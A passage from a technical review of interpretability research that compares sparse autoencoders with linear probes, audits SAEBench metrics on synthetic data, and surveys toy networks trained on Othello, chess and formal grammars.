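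Kantamneni and colleagues also found that weak baselines can make SAEs look better than they are. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the ordinary methods in 2.2% of comparisons. When the SAE probes could use each latent's highest value over the whole text, their win rate rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% after the researchers added an ordinary probe that also combined information from all the tokens.

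Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that their benchmark reproduces the gap in this study, but the results agree less closely than that suggests because the two studies tested SAEs differently. On SynthSAEBench, a single raw latent had to detect each feature. On the language models, the SAE probes could use labels to select, weight and combine up to 128 latents, and they still performed worse than the logistic probes. A closer test on synthetic data would train k-sparse probes and full probes on the same small sets of labels.

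### New combinations of features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested their probes on samples from the same generator as the training data, with the same trees and correlations. A detector that relies on which features usually fire together can do well on such a test. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on feature combinations absent from the training data.

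Their simplest case has three features in two dimensions, at most two of which fire together. Suppose the directions are 120 degrees apart, with feature 1 twice as long as the other two, and that strengths vary evenly between 0 and 1. The task is to tell whether the strength of feature 1 is above 0.5. The training data contains features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never features 1 and 3. A linear probe can then get every training sample right with a rule equivalent to

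$$2c_1 - c_3 > 1$$

where $c_1$ and $c_3$ are the strengths of features 1 and 3. In training, $c_3$ is zero whenever feature 1 fires, so the rule reduces to $c_1 > 0.5$. When features 1 and 3 fire together, the rule requires $c_1$ to be above $0.5 + 0.5c_3$. The probe then misses half of the positive cases, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

The activation still contains enough information to recover the strengths perfectly. Each pair of features covers a different part of the plane, so a nonlinear method could work out which pair is active and then calculate the strengths. An SAE encoder is nonlinear, but it failed for another reason. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave their SAE a larger encoder, it recovered the strengths almost perfectly on the training combinations, but it assigned samples from the new combination to pairs it had seen in training.

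Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared linear probes and SAEs with sparse coding, which ConSDL also uses in place of an encoder. Their larger experiments used between 50 and 10,000 features, typically with 10 active per sample and no hierarchy. When feature 1 fired, the other nine active features came from the first half of the list in training and from the second half in the test. They gave the linear method the true strengths of all the features during training, far more information than an ordinary probe receives. They then fitted the same kind of logistic classifier to each method's output.

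When given the true directions, sparse coding had an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations at every size. When it had to learn the directions, it reached 0.92 with up to 500 features, compared with 0.83 for the linear probe. SAEs did not consistently improve on the raw activations.

The SAEs did poorly mainly because their decoder directions were inaccurate. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept those directions and replaced the encoder with sparse coding, the match between true and estimated strengths hardly improved for most designs. Choi and colleagues found the same on their synthetic data when the directions were poor. TopK was an exception in small models, where it learned fairly accurate directions. With 5,000 or more features, sparse coding also failed to learn good directions, and the linear probe was more accurate.

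These results are weaker evidence about well-trained SAEs, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues used only 5,000 training samples in most experiments. They report that more data does not close the gap, but they tested at most 100,000 samples, and SynthSAEBench recommends 2,000 times as many. Their JumpReLU SAE's recovery got worse with more data, which suggests a training problem.

The failure of linear probes is better established, since the three-feature example does not depend on the amount of data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also cite theoretical bounds, including Garg and colleagues' bound for linear recovery. For a million features with 100 active, they estimate that nonlinear recovery requires roughly 920 dimensions and linear recovery 20,000. SynthSAEBench-16k also has fewer dimensions than the linear bound requires, yet linear probes work well on it because the bound covers even the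 least favourable combinations of features, while F1 is an average over typical samples. A high F1 on the benchmark therefore does not show that a probe would work on combinations it has not seen.

A hierarchy could make the problem worse by giving probes more reliable shortcuts, as in the "animal" example. An experimenter could test this with SynthSAEBench by training probes on the standard data and then measuring their recall after removing all the children from some parents or replacing the usual children with features from other trees.

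Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on eight text classification tasks. The table gives their average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Linear probe | SAE | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21 | 92.21 | 92.38 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 95.62 | 94.63 | 95.79 |

Sparse coding was slightly better than the linear probe on both models, but a difference of 0.17 percentage points matters little in practice. The SAE for Pythia was trained on only 50,000 tokens. These tasks also do not test new combinations, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public benchmark of natural text does.

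### What each tool is for when labels are missing

On current evidence, a probe is better than an SAE at detecting a known concept when labeled examples are available. Even with as few as two examples, Kantamneni and colleagues found no average benefit from SAEs. Without labels, researchers can't train a probe, but they can still use an SAE to find candidate concepts.

Kantamneni and colleagues give two examples of such discoveries. One SAE latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but disagreed with many labels in CoLA, a standard dataset for judging grammar. Many of these sentences turned out to be ungrammatical but labeled as grammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 CoLA sentences, the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the latent was more accurate than a logistic probe, probably because the probe had learned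 from those labels.

In the other example, a latent that fired on full stops was good at separating AI-written text from human text. It led Kantamneni and colleagues to discover a flaw in the dataset, whose AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. They later found both problems with ordinary probes as well, by checking where a probe disagreed with the labels and which tokens gave it the highest scores. Those probes still needed a labelled dataset, whereas an SAE's latents exist before anyone chooses a task, and each can have its own description.

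A researcher can also use an SAE and a probe in sequence, first using a latent to identify a possible concept, then labeling some texts for that concept and training a probe on them. The texts should include many on which the latent does not fire. If absorption has stopped an "animal" latent from firing on dogs, a researcher who labels texts as negative because the latent does not fire will train the probe to miss dogs too.

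## Testing real-model metrics on synthetic data

Researchers use several proxy metrics, including the k-sparse probe, to rank SAEs on real models. Synthetic data can test these metrics as well as the SAEs. An experimenter trains a range of SAEs on synthetic activations, scores each one both with a proxy metric and against the true features, and compares the two rankings. Chanin did this in May 2026 for three metrics from SAEBench. His audit also tested six SAEBench metrics on real models.

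### The three metrics

Sparse probing scores an SAE by the accuracy of k-sparse probes trained to detect a set of concepts.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether deleting a few latents can remove a bias from a classifier. Suppose a classifier learns to separate professors from nurses using only texts about male professors and female nurses. It will rely partly on gender. The experimenter sets the $N$ latents most associated with gender to zero and tests the classifier on texts with every combination of gender and profession. The score is

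$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{deleted}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{fair}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where $A_{\text{biased}}$ and $A_{\text{deleted}}$ are the classifier's accuracies before and after the deletion, and $A_{\text{fair}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If these are 0.70, 0.76 and 0.94, the score is 0.25.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether deleting the latents for one class leaves related classes intact. The experimenter trains one probe for each of several professions, deletes the $N$ latents that matter most to one probe, and subtracts the other probes' average drop in accuracy from the targeted probe's drop. If the dentist probe's accuracy drops by 0.20 and the others' by an average of 0.02, the score is 0.18. The published formula has the opposite sign, apparently by mistake, since a higher score is supposed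 to be better.

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed SCR and TPP from a method in which a person inspects latents and deletes the irrelevant ones. Chanin treats $N = 10$ as the standard setting for both metrics, while the main results in the SAEBench paper use $N = 20$. Karvonen and colleagues report in the SAEBench paper that comparisons between designs are similar for $N$ from 5 to 50 but not at 500.

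### Building the tasks from feature trees

Chanin replaced the texts with activations from SynthSAEBench-16k and the human concepts with its true features. An SAE with 4,096 latents should learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features, so he used tasks about the other 12,288 features as a negative control.

| Metric | Synthetic task | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Detect one feature, or a combination of two or three | Do features 17 and 1,098 both fire? | 92 tasks |
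| TPP | Separate four siblings at level 3 | Features 2,688 to 2,691 | 60 groups, half of them outside the top 4,096 |
| SCR | Remove one feature's influence on a probe for another | Target 317, spurious feature 1,422 | 9 to 12 pairs per random seed |

The combinations allow for human concepts that cover several features. For example, a model might represent "the letter L" with one feature for the capital and another for the lower case. The four TPP siblings exclude one another, as professions do in the original test. The two SCR features come from different trees, so that gating and exclusion can't stop them from firing separately or together.

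Each evaluation draws its tasks from a pool of 60,000 activations, which is small for rare features. Chanin aimed for 2,000 samples per sibling in the TPP groups, but by the firing rates estimated earlier, a typical level 3 feature fires only about 100 times in the pool if it is in the top 4,096 and about 40 times if it is not. Each TPP score is therefore based on few samples, although averaging over many groups reduces the noise.

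SCR has the opposite bias, towards frequent features. Chanin required at least 100 samples in which both features fire. If the two fire independently, each must fire in about 4% of the 60,000 samples, and few features below the roots fire that often. The example pair in the table would fire together in only about three samples.

### The SAEs and controls

The main panel has 35 SAEs, with L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit designs each at L0 values from 15 to 45 in steps of 5. Chanin added the perfect oracle described earlier, whose MCC and F1 are both 1, and three degraded versions of the JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 25. The first has random weights, the second has random weights and a threshold that brings L0 back to about 25, and the third has its decoder directions shuffled among its latents.

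### How well the metrics track the true features

Chanin compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the SAEs in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The table covers only the trained SAEs. The small, medium and large settings are $k$ = 1, 4 and 16 for sparse probing, and $N$ = 10, 100 and 500 for TPP and SCR.

| Metric and features | MCC, small | MCC, medium | MCC, large | F1, small | F1, medium | F1, large |
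|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single, top 4,096 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.46 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined, top 4,096 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Sparse probing, combined, mixed | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Sparse probing, single, outside | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 | −0.35 | −0.58 | −0.37 |
| Sparse probing, combined, outside | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
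| TPP, top 4,096 | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.49 |
| TPP, outside | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 | −0.03 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| SCR, top 4,096 | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 | 0.41 | −0.34 | −0.42 |

If the 35 SAEs were unrelated, a correlation would exceed 0.33 in absolute value by chance only about 5% of the time. They are really five designs at seven L0 values, so a correlation of that size is weaker evidence than it would be for 35 unrelated SAEs. Chanin also ran many of the non-standard settings on only 15 SAEs, for which the corresponding threshold is about 0.5.

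Sparse probing does best. It tracks MCC on features the SAEs should have learned and mostly doesn't track it on the others. But at $k = 16$ it can hardly separate a mediocre SAE from a good one, because its accuracy on single features is above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, while their MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79.

The hierarchy probably contributes to these high scores. A typical level 2 feature fires on about 0.36% of samples and its parent on about 1.4%. A probe that used only the parent's latent would catch every firing of the child and give a false positive on about 1% of the samples where the child doesn't fire. On a test set with equal numbers of both, its accuracy would be about 0.995, even if the SAE had no latent for the child. Drawing the negatives from samples where a sibling fires would make the test much harder. The parent shortcut would also work for level 3 features outside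 the top 4,096, because all their parents are in the top 4,096, so features outside the trees are a cleaner negative control.

### Why TPP and SCR might fail

At its standard setting, TPP barely correlates with MCC and correlates strongly and negatively with F1. It also correlates better with MCC on features that the SAEs have no latents for. Chanin suggests that TPP may respond to how an SAE mixes those features with others.

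L0 could explain part of the pattern. In the SAEBench paper, Karvonen and colleagues were surprised that TPP gave higher scores to SAEs with an L0 above 400. Raising L0 lowers F1 for most designs but leaves MCC level or slightly higher. A metric that simply increased with L0 would therefore correlate positively with MCC and negatively with F1, as TPP does on the top 4,096 features when $N$ is 100 or 500. Comparing SAEs at the same L0 would test this explanation.

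The way TPP selects latents may be another cause. Karvonen and colleagues give latent $j$ the importance

$$I_j = (d_j \cdot w)(\bar f_j^{+} - \bar f_j^{-})$$

where $d_j$ is its decoder direction, $w$ the probe's weights, and $\bar f_j^{+}$ and $\bar f_j^{-}$ the latent's average values on samples with and without the class. For a sibling's latent, both factors are negative, so the product is positive. If the program follows this formula literally, the ten most important latents in a perfect SAE include those of all four siblings. Deleting them would bring every probe down to chance and give a TPP score near 0, whereas deleting only the correct latent would give about 0.5.

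When $N = 10$, SCR tracks MCC about as well as single-feature probing does, but it still ranks the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This is possibly because the biased classifier can detect the spurious feature through its descendants, which have separate latents in the oracle. Each deletion would remove more of the bias in an SAE that mixes the descendants into the parent's latent, so hedging could raise the SCR score.

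The correlation between SCR and MCC turns negative by $N = 50$ (−0.31) and reaches −0.64 at $N = 500$. Deleting 500 latents removes an eighth of the SAE, quite possibly including the latent for the target feature. A perfect SAE would then lose all its information about the target, while a poor one that spread the target over many latents would keep some. The result at 500 matters less in practice because the SAEBench paper had already warned against that setting, but 50 is within the range it considered reliable.

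### Variant synthetic models

Chanin repeated the tests on three variants of SynthSAEBench-16k, training five new SAEs on each. The table gives rank correlations with MCC for the trained SAEs.

| Metric | Standard model | Features fire half as often | Features fire 1.5 times as often | Strengths vary 2.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, $k = 16$ | 0.49 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
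| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.65 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.90 |

Chanin concludes that the swing in SCR's correlation from 0.90 to −0.10 is too large to result from sampling noise. That is doubtful with only five SAEs per variant, because if the true correlation were 0.65 throughout, a panel of five would show −0.10 or lower roughly one time in ten. He attributes the 0.00 for sparse probing to the way MCC changes with L0 on that variant, but treats the −0.10 for SCR as a failure of the metric. Neither value is strong evidence. He lists as a limitation that the SCR results combine real differences between the models with noise from using one seed.

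TPP seems to track MCC better on the variants. With the oracle and degraded controls included, its correlation with MCC on the top 4,096 features is between 0.65 and 0.77, compared with 0.18 on the standard model. Much of this correlation could come from the easy task of telling the oracle from the random SAEs. Still, the higher values mean that the near-zero result is partly specific to one synthetic model.

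The negative control also weakens when features fire more often or vary more in strength. Sparse probing on single features outside the top 4,096 then correlates with MCC at about 0.7. Chanin explains that a probe can then detect these features through latents for related ones.

SCR is also sensitive to how the probes are trained. On the standard model with the controls included, raising the probe batch size from 16 to 64 lowered SCR's correlation with MCC from 0.79 to 0.54.

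### Repeating the same measurement on a real model

A metric's score should not depend much on the random seed. To test this, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents. From the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores, he calculated how far apart two SAEs must be before a single run of each shows a reliable difference:

$$|\Delta|^* \approx 3.93\,s$$

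The table includes three metrics that he tested only on real models. Sae-probes is a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled. The other two are automated interpretability, which tests a language model's descriptions of latents, and RAVEL, a causal editing test like the Tokyo and Paris example described earlier.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
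|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, $N = 10$ | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself.

Training adds more noise. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAE variants with three seeds each. The variants differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used. Only seven of 34 scores clearly reflected differences between the variants: four reconstruction measures, sae-probes at two settings, and RAVEL's disentanglement score. For nine others, including SCR and TPP at $N = 10$, a different variant scored best with each seed.

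Reconstruction error was the steadiest measure, but it can still be misleading. Korznikov and colleagues found SAEs that reconstructed synthetic data fairly well while recovering almost none of its true features.

### Metrics that fall during training

Chanin also tracked four SAEs on Gemma 2-2B over 1.5 billion training tokens. At $N = 50$ and above, TPP fell for all four after the first 100 million tokens. At the standard setting of $N = 10$, it rose for all four, so the abstract's claim that TPP fails several tests at that setting must depend on the noise and the synthetic results. SCR at $N = 10$ fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

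Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2024 that both scores rise on average during training. This is compatible with Chanin's finding, because the scores may rise early and then decline. In the earlier work, SCR reached 85% of its final value within 20 million tokens, and training stopped at about 200 million, whereas Chanin measured the trend from 100 million to 1.5 billion.

Chanin assumes that more training makes an SAE better, so he treats a metric that declines during training as faulty. But Karvonen and colleagues note in their public write-up of SAEBench that absorption increases with training time. An SAE could therefore become worse at isolating concepts even as its reconstruction improves, and a good metric would reflect that. Someone could settle the question by saving SAEs at intervals during training on SynthSAEBench and comparing SCR with MCC and F1 at each point. Chanin's synthetic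 panel contains only fully trained SAEs.

### The shuffled decoder

Chanin also built two of the degraded controls for a real SAE, a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents. He ran some of the metrics on fewer tasks to save computing time, so the scores are comparable only within this table.

| SAE | Sparse probing, $k = 5$ | Sae-probes, $k = 5$ | Automated interpretability | TPP, $N = 10$ | SCR, $N = 10$ | RAVEL |
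|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.046 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.004 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random weights, same L0 | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder ruins the reconstruction, but it doesn't affect either kind of sparse probing or automated interpretability, because those metrics use only the encoder. SCR and RAVEL clearly detect the damage. TPP drops too, but its original score of 0.046 has a standard deviation of 0.029, so the drop is less far outside the noise than Chanin states. He recommends avoiding SCR and TPP, but that would leave RAVEL as the only one of the six metrics that can detect this fault.

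The control also qualifies the good result for sparse probing. Sparse probing tracks MCC even though it does not use the decoder and MCC depends only on the decoder. The two can agree because ordinary training improves the encoder and decoder together. A new design that improved one at the expense of the other could make the two metrics disagree, and nothing in the synthetic panel would reveal this in advance.

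The random SAE sets a high baseline, with a probe accuracy of about 0.745. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also uses a random baseline, reporting how similar the decoders of different training runs are relative to random dictionaries. In some runs with limited computing power, reconstruction appeared to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random level.

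### Metrics that synthetic data cannot test

Automated interpretability needs text for a language model to read, but SynthSAEBench produces only vectors. RAVEL needs a model whose answers can change after an edit, but the generator has no later layers to produce answers. For both metrics, the audit can therefore measure noise and behaviour during training but not agreement with the true features.

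Chanin deliberately left out three other SAEBench metrics. The unlearning test needs a chat model from which to remove dangerous biological knowledge. The other two, which measure absorption and the structure of the latent space, diagnose particular faults rather than score overall quality. A synthetic version of the absorption metric seems possible, however, because a synthetic model can supply the activations, the labels for a parent feature and the probe for that feature's direction that the SAEBench version requires. It would also be the most direct use of the known trees, because the experimenter could check each reported case of absorption against the parent's actual firings.

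### Circularity

Chanin relies on SynthSAEBench to judge the metrics in SAEBench, but part of the argument for SynthSAEBench comes from SAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend SynthSAEBench's realism by showing that it reproduces known results from language models, including the mismatch between good reconstruction and good latents. The main example of that mismatch is Matryoshka SAEs, which Karvonen and colleagues found did best on TPP, SCR, RAVEL and absorption despite slightly worse reconstruction. If TPP and SCR are unreliable, two of those four results no longer count as evidence that Matryoshka SAEs learn better features, and the agreement between the two benchmarks is weaker than it looked.

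The argument is only partly circular. RAVEL and absorption still support the Matryoshka result, and the tests of noise and training on real models don't use synthetic data. SCR's ranking of the oracle is also hard to attribute to unrealistic data, because the oracle is perfect by definition for the features the tasks use. The favourable result for sparse probing depends more on the synthetic model. It could change if real features had different firing rates, were not single directions, or matched human concepts less closely than Chanin's combinations do.

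Chanin acknowledges most of these limits. SynthSAEBench-16k is one kind of synthetic model, and he leaves open whether the results hold for others. The training tests use only Gemma 2-2B, and the comparison of different designs uses one seed per SAE. He also writes that nobody can be certain even the metrics that pass are correct on language models, because they may still have biases that cannot be measured without the true features.

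## Training a network on data whose structure is known

The SynthSAEBench generator fixes every feature direction in advance. An experimenter can instead generate inputs with a known structure, train a real network on them, and apply SAEs and probes to the resulting activations. The network then learns its own feature directions, which need not be random. Because the network also has an output, the experimenter can change one latent's value and measure the effect on the network's behaviour.

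The drawback is that the experimenter no longer knows the true features. A chess program can show that there is a knight on f3, but not how a network represents that knight or whether the network has a separate feature for it. *InterpBench* (2024), which provides semi-synthetic networks for testing interpretability methods, similarly notes that SAE latents can be easy to interpret and can reconstruct most of an activation without being the variables that the network uses.

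The main experiments differ in how much the experimenter knows:

| Experiment | Inputs | Labels | Internal directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small superposition networks | Generated | Exact | Known from the weights |
| Chess and Othello networks | Game transcripts | Exact, computed from the moves | Unknown; probes give estimates |
| Formal-language networks | Generated by a grammar | Exact for the grammar's categories | Unknown |
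| GPT-2 on a sentence-completion task | Sentences built from templates | Exact for three attributes | Unknown; estimated from averages |

All four date from 2024 and mostly use older SAE designs, so their scores do not show what current SAEs could achieve.

### Small superposition networks

The toy network that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 compresses a list of feature strengths $x$ into a shorter activation $h$ and then tries to recover it:

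$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction the network learned for one feature, so the experimenter can compare an SAE's decoder with the true directions.

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* describes a network that represents four features in two dimensions. The features form two pairs, like two colours and two shapes, and each sample contains one colour and one shape. The network placed the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of the other. SynthSAEBench lacks this arrangement because its mutually exclusive sibling features have random directions.

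The SAEs mostly learned diagonal directions, each halfway between a colour and a shape. An independent calculation shows why an L1 penalty favours them. If a colour has strength $x$ and a shape has strength $y$, the two correct latents have a total value of $x + y$. The nearest diagonals reconstruct the same activation exactly with a total of $\sqrt{2}\max(x, y)$. The diagonal total is 29% lower if the two strengths are always equal, and 6% lower on average if they vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1.

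When 75% of the samples contained only one feature, SAEs found the true features more often, but still not reliably. The penalty does not explain these failures. A single feature incurs a penalty of $x$ with its own latent and $\sqrt{2}x$ with diagonal latents. By the same calculation, the true features should have the lower penalty once more than 22% of samples contain a single feature, or 59% if the strengths in a pair are always equal. Training probably stopped at a worse solution in many of these runs.

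The experiment is also unusually small. Two sets of $n$ features have $n^2$ combinations, so for $n = 2$ there are four features and four combinations. With larger sets, each combination becomes rare, and the post predicts that SAEs will learn the separate features.

An unreviewed forum post from 2026 describes causal tests on a similar network. Its author matched SAE latents to true features by cosine similarity, then removed or amplified each latent. In a deliberately weak SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present alone, including one with a cosine similarity of 0.92. In the best SAE, this happened with 2 of 22. Removing a latent that isn't firing cannot change the network's output, so a latent with the correct direction may still not be useful for editing.

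### Chess and Othello

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced a network trained to predict legal moves from transcripts of Othello games. A transcript lists only the moves, and a player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs turns them over, so a reader has to work out the current board. Othello has far too many possible games to memorise, but its rules are simple enough for a program to label the state of every square.

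Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used this network and a similar one for chess. Both have eight layers and 512 dimensions. The Othello network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and the chess network on 16 million human games. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on activations taken after the sixth layer.

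Their labels say which piece is on which square. Twelve kinds of piece and 64 squares give 768 properties for chess, and two colours of disc give 128 for Othello. They scored the SAEs in two ways:

- **Coverage** finds the latent that best detects each property, trying several thresholds, and averages the resulting F1 values over all the properties.
- **Board reconstruction** first finds every latent that predicts a property with a precision of at least 0.95. On new games, it counts a property as present if any of its latents fires, and computes the F1 for the whole board.

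The best results were as follows:

| Game and score | SAE on a network with random weights | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, board reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, board reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

An SAE can reconstruct the board well but still have low coverage if it splits one property among many latents. Suppose ten latents each fire on a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3, and on no other positions. Together they detect the knight perfectly, but each has an F1 of only 0.18.

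The Othello coverage is weaker than the comparison with random weights suggests. Averaged over a whole game, about half the squares are occupied, so each property holds about a quarter of the time. A latent that always fired would have an average F1 of about 0.4, not far below the coverage of 0.52. In chess, the same baseline is below 0.1, so the coverage of 0.48 is more informative. In a 2024 report by Robert Aizi, cited in *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), SAEs found only 9 of 180 Othello board features.

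Probes outperform SAE latents by much more here than on SynthSAEBench, where their F1 values were 0.97 and 0.88 respectively. The SAEs may have missed the network's features, or the network may not have a separate feature for each piece on each square. A probe can be accurate in either case, because it can combine several of the network's variables.

SAEs with 8,192 latents looked no better than SAEs with 4,096 on the usual measures, reconstruction and sparsity, but they scored higher on coverage and board reconstruction, which use the board labels.

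### Two ways to label the same board

A probe's success can depend on the choice of labels. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares linear probes on the Othello network's activations with probes on a record of who placed each disc where, ignoring any later flips. The table gives their accuracy.

| Labels for each square | Probe on the record of moves | Probe on the network's activations |
|---|---|---|
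| Black, white or empty | 0.768 | 0.745 |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 0.808 | 0.986 |

Linear probes on the activations did no better than probes on the record of moves when the labels gave each piece's colour. They recovered nearly the whole board when the labels were instead relative to the player whose turn it was. Both sets of labels describe the same position, but a linear probe cannot convert between them because "black" means "mine" on black's turn and "theirs" on white's.

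Karvonen and colleagues avoided the problem by using only activations from just before white's moves, when the two sets of labels are equivalent. If they had used colour labels on every move, the SAEs could have scored badly even after learning the network's real features.

Board positions also differ from text in how many features are active at once. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that dictionary features were far denser in an Othello network than in language models. In the Othello network's late layers, an average of close to 128 features were active at once, and the network has only 128 dimensions. SAEs rely on sparse features, so poor results on Othello may not carry over to text.

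### Networks trained on formal grammars

A probabilistic grammar generates sequences by repeatedly replacing symbols according to fixed rules. For example, a sentence becomes a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and the noun phrase may become an adjective and a noun. The program that generates a sequence can therefore record its full structure.

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on three formal languages. Dyck-2 consists of correctly matched brackets of two types. Expr consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator written first. The third is a fragment of English with six parts of speech and ten words for each. The networks had two layers and 128 dimensions, and more than 99% of the sequences they generated were valid. The SAEs had between 128 and 1,024 latents and used activations from the first layer.

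Counting how many expressions are still missing helps in generating a valid Expr sequence. The count starts at 1. A digit lowers it by 1, an operator with two operands raises it by 1, and an operator with three raises it by 2. After each symbol of the sequence "two-operand operator, digit, three-operand operator, digit, digit, digit", the count is 2, 1, 3, 2, 1 and 0. One latent fired almost exactly when the count was 1, with a correlation of 0.97.

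The English grammar contains two kinds of hierarchy. An adjective can be part of a noun phrase, which is a part-whole relation. Each of the ten adjectives is also a kind of adjective, and this second relation could produce absorption. Menon and colleagues did not measure absorption, but their correlations provide some evidence about it. If the ten words in a part of speech are equally common, a latent that missed one of them could have a correlation of at most $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$ with that part of speech. The best latents reached 0.96 for verbs, 0.99 for adjectives and 1.00 for adverbs, so they probably responded to all ten words. The correlation for conjunctions was 0.93, so that latent may have missed one.

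This is not strong evidence that SAEs avoid absorption. The SAE with these latents could activate 128 of them at once in a 128-dimensional space, so there was little pressure to reduce the number of active latents by keeping a parent latent inactive.

Results also depended heavily on the training settings. The next table shows the percentage of generated sequences that were still valid when SAE reconstructions replaced the networks' activations.

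| Language | L1, no normalisation | TopK, no normalisation | TopK, inputs and reconstructions normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | 0.01 | 49.27 | 0.06 |
| Expr | 33.31 | 99.88 | 0.00 |
| English | 0.29 | 92.46 | 0.37 |

These are averages over all widths and sparsity settings, and each SAE had only 5,000 training steps. The poor L1 results may partly reflect bad settings or too little training.

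### Latents that match a concept but have no effect

Menon and colleagues next tested whether the networks used what the latents had detected. They fixed the Expr latent at zero, at its highest value or at the negative of that value, and let the network complete unfinished sequences. Four of the sequences needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the network produced that many at every setting. Fixing the adjective latent likewise had almost no effect on which parts of speech the English network generated.

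They conclude that a latent can correlate with a concept without influencing the network. One possible reason is redundancy. In this grammar an adjective is always followed by a noun, so the network could predict the noun from the particular adjective, without a general "adjective" feature. Other latents would still encode which adjective appeared after the edit.

To encourage latents with effects, Menon and colleagues added a term to the SAE's loss:

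$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}} = \left\| g(\lambda f_1 + (1-\lambda) f_2) - \left(\lambda g(f_1) + (1-\lambda) g(f_2)\right) \right\|_2^2$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the latent values for two similar tokens in one sequence, $g$ maps latent values to the network's output, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The loss is low if mixing the latents mixes the outputs in the same proportion.

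With this loss, they found latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that changed the output as expected. For instance, raising an adjective latent made nouns more likely. But once an edit noticeably changed the mix of parts of speech, far fewer of the generated sentences were grammatical.

The new loss also favours only some features, because it rewards latents whose effect on the output is nearly linear. The favoured features are mostly those the network can use without attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens. In this grammar, what may follow an adjective, verb or adverb never depends on the rest of the sentence, but what may follow a noun does. The bracket and arithmetic languages require information from earlier tokens, and the new loss produced no interpretable latents for either.

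### Later work on grammars, taxonomies and hidden states

*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) returned to the formal-language setting and scored several SAE designs by the F1 of their latents. Other recent work uses better-controlled hierarchies but focuses on how networks learn. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) uses random grammars that all share one fixed tree. If each symbol produces two others and the tree has three levels, every sequence has eight visible symbols. An exact algorithm gives the probability of each hidden symbol, so experimenters know the best inference any network could make.

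*Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) found that a grammar's sparsity determines whether a transformer learns the grammar's levels one after another or all at once. When it learns them in order, an experimenter could train SAEs on snapshots of the network from different points in training and check whether latents for a level appear only after the network has learned that level.

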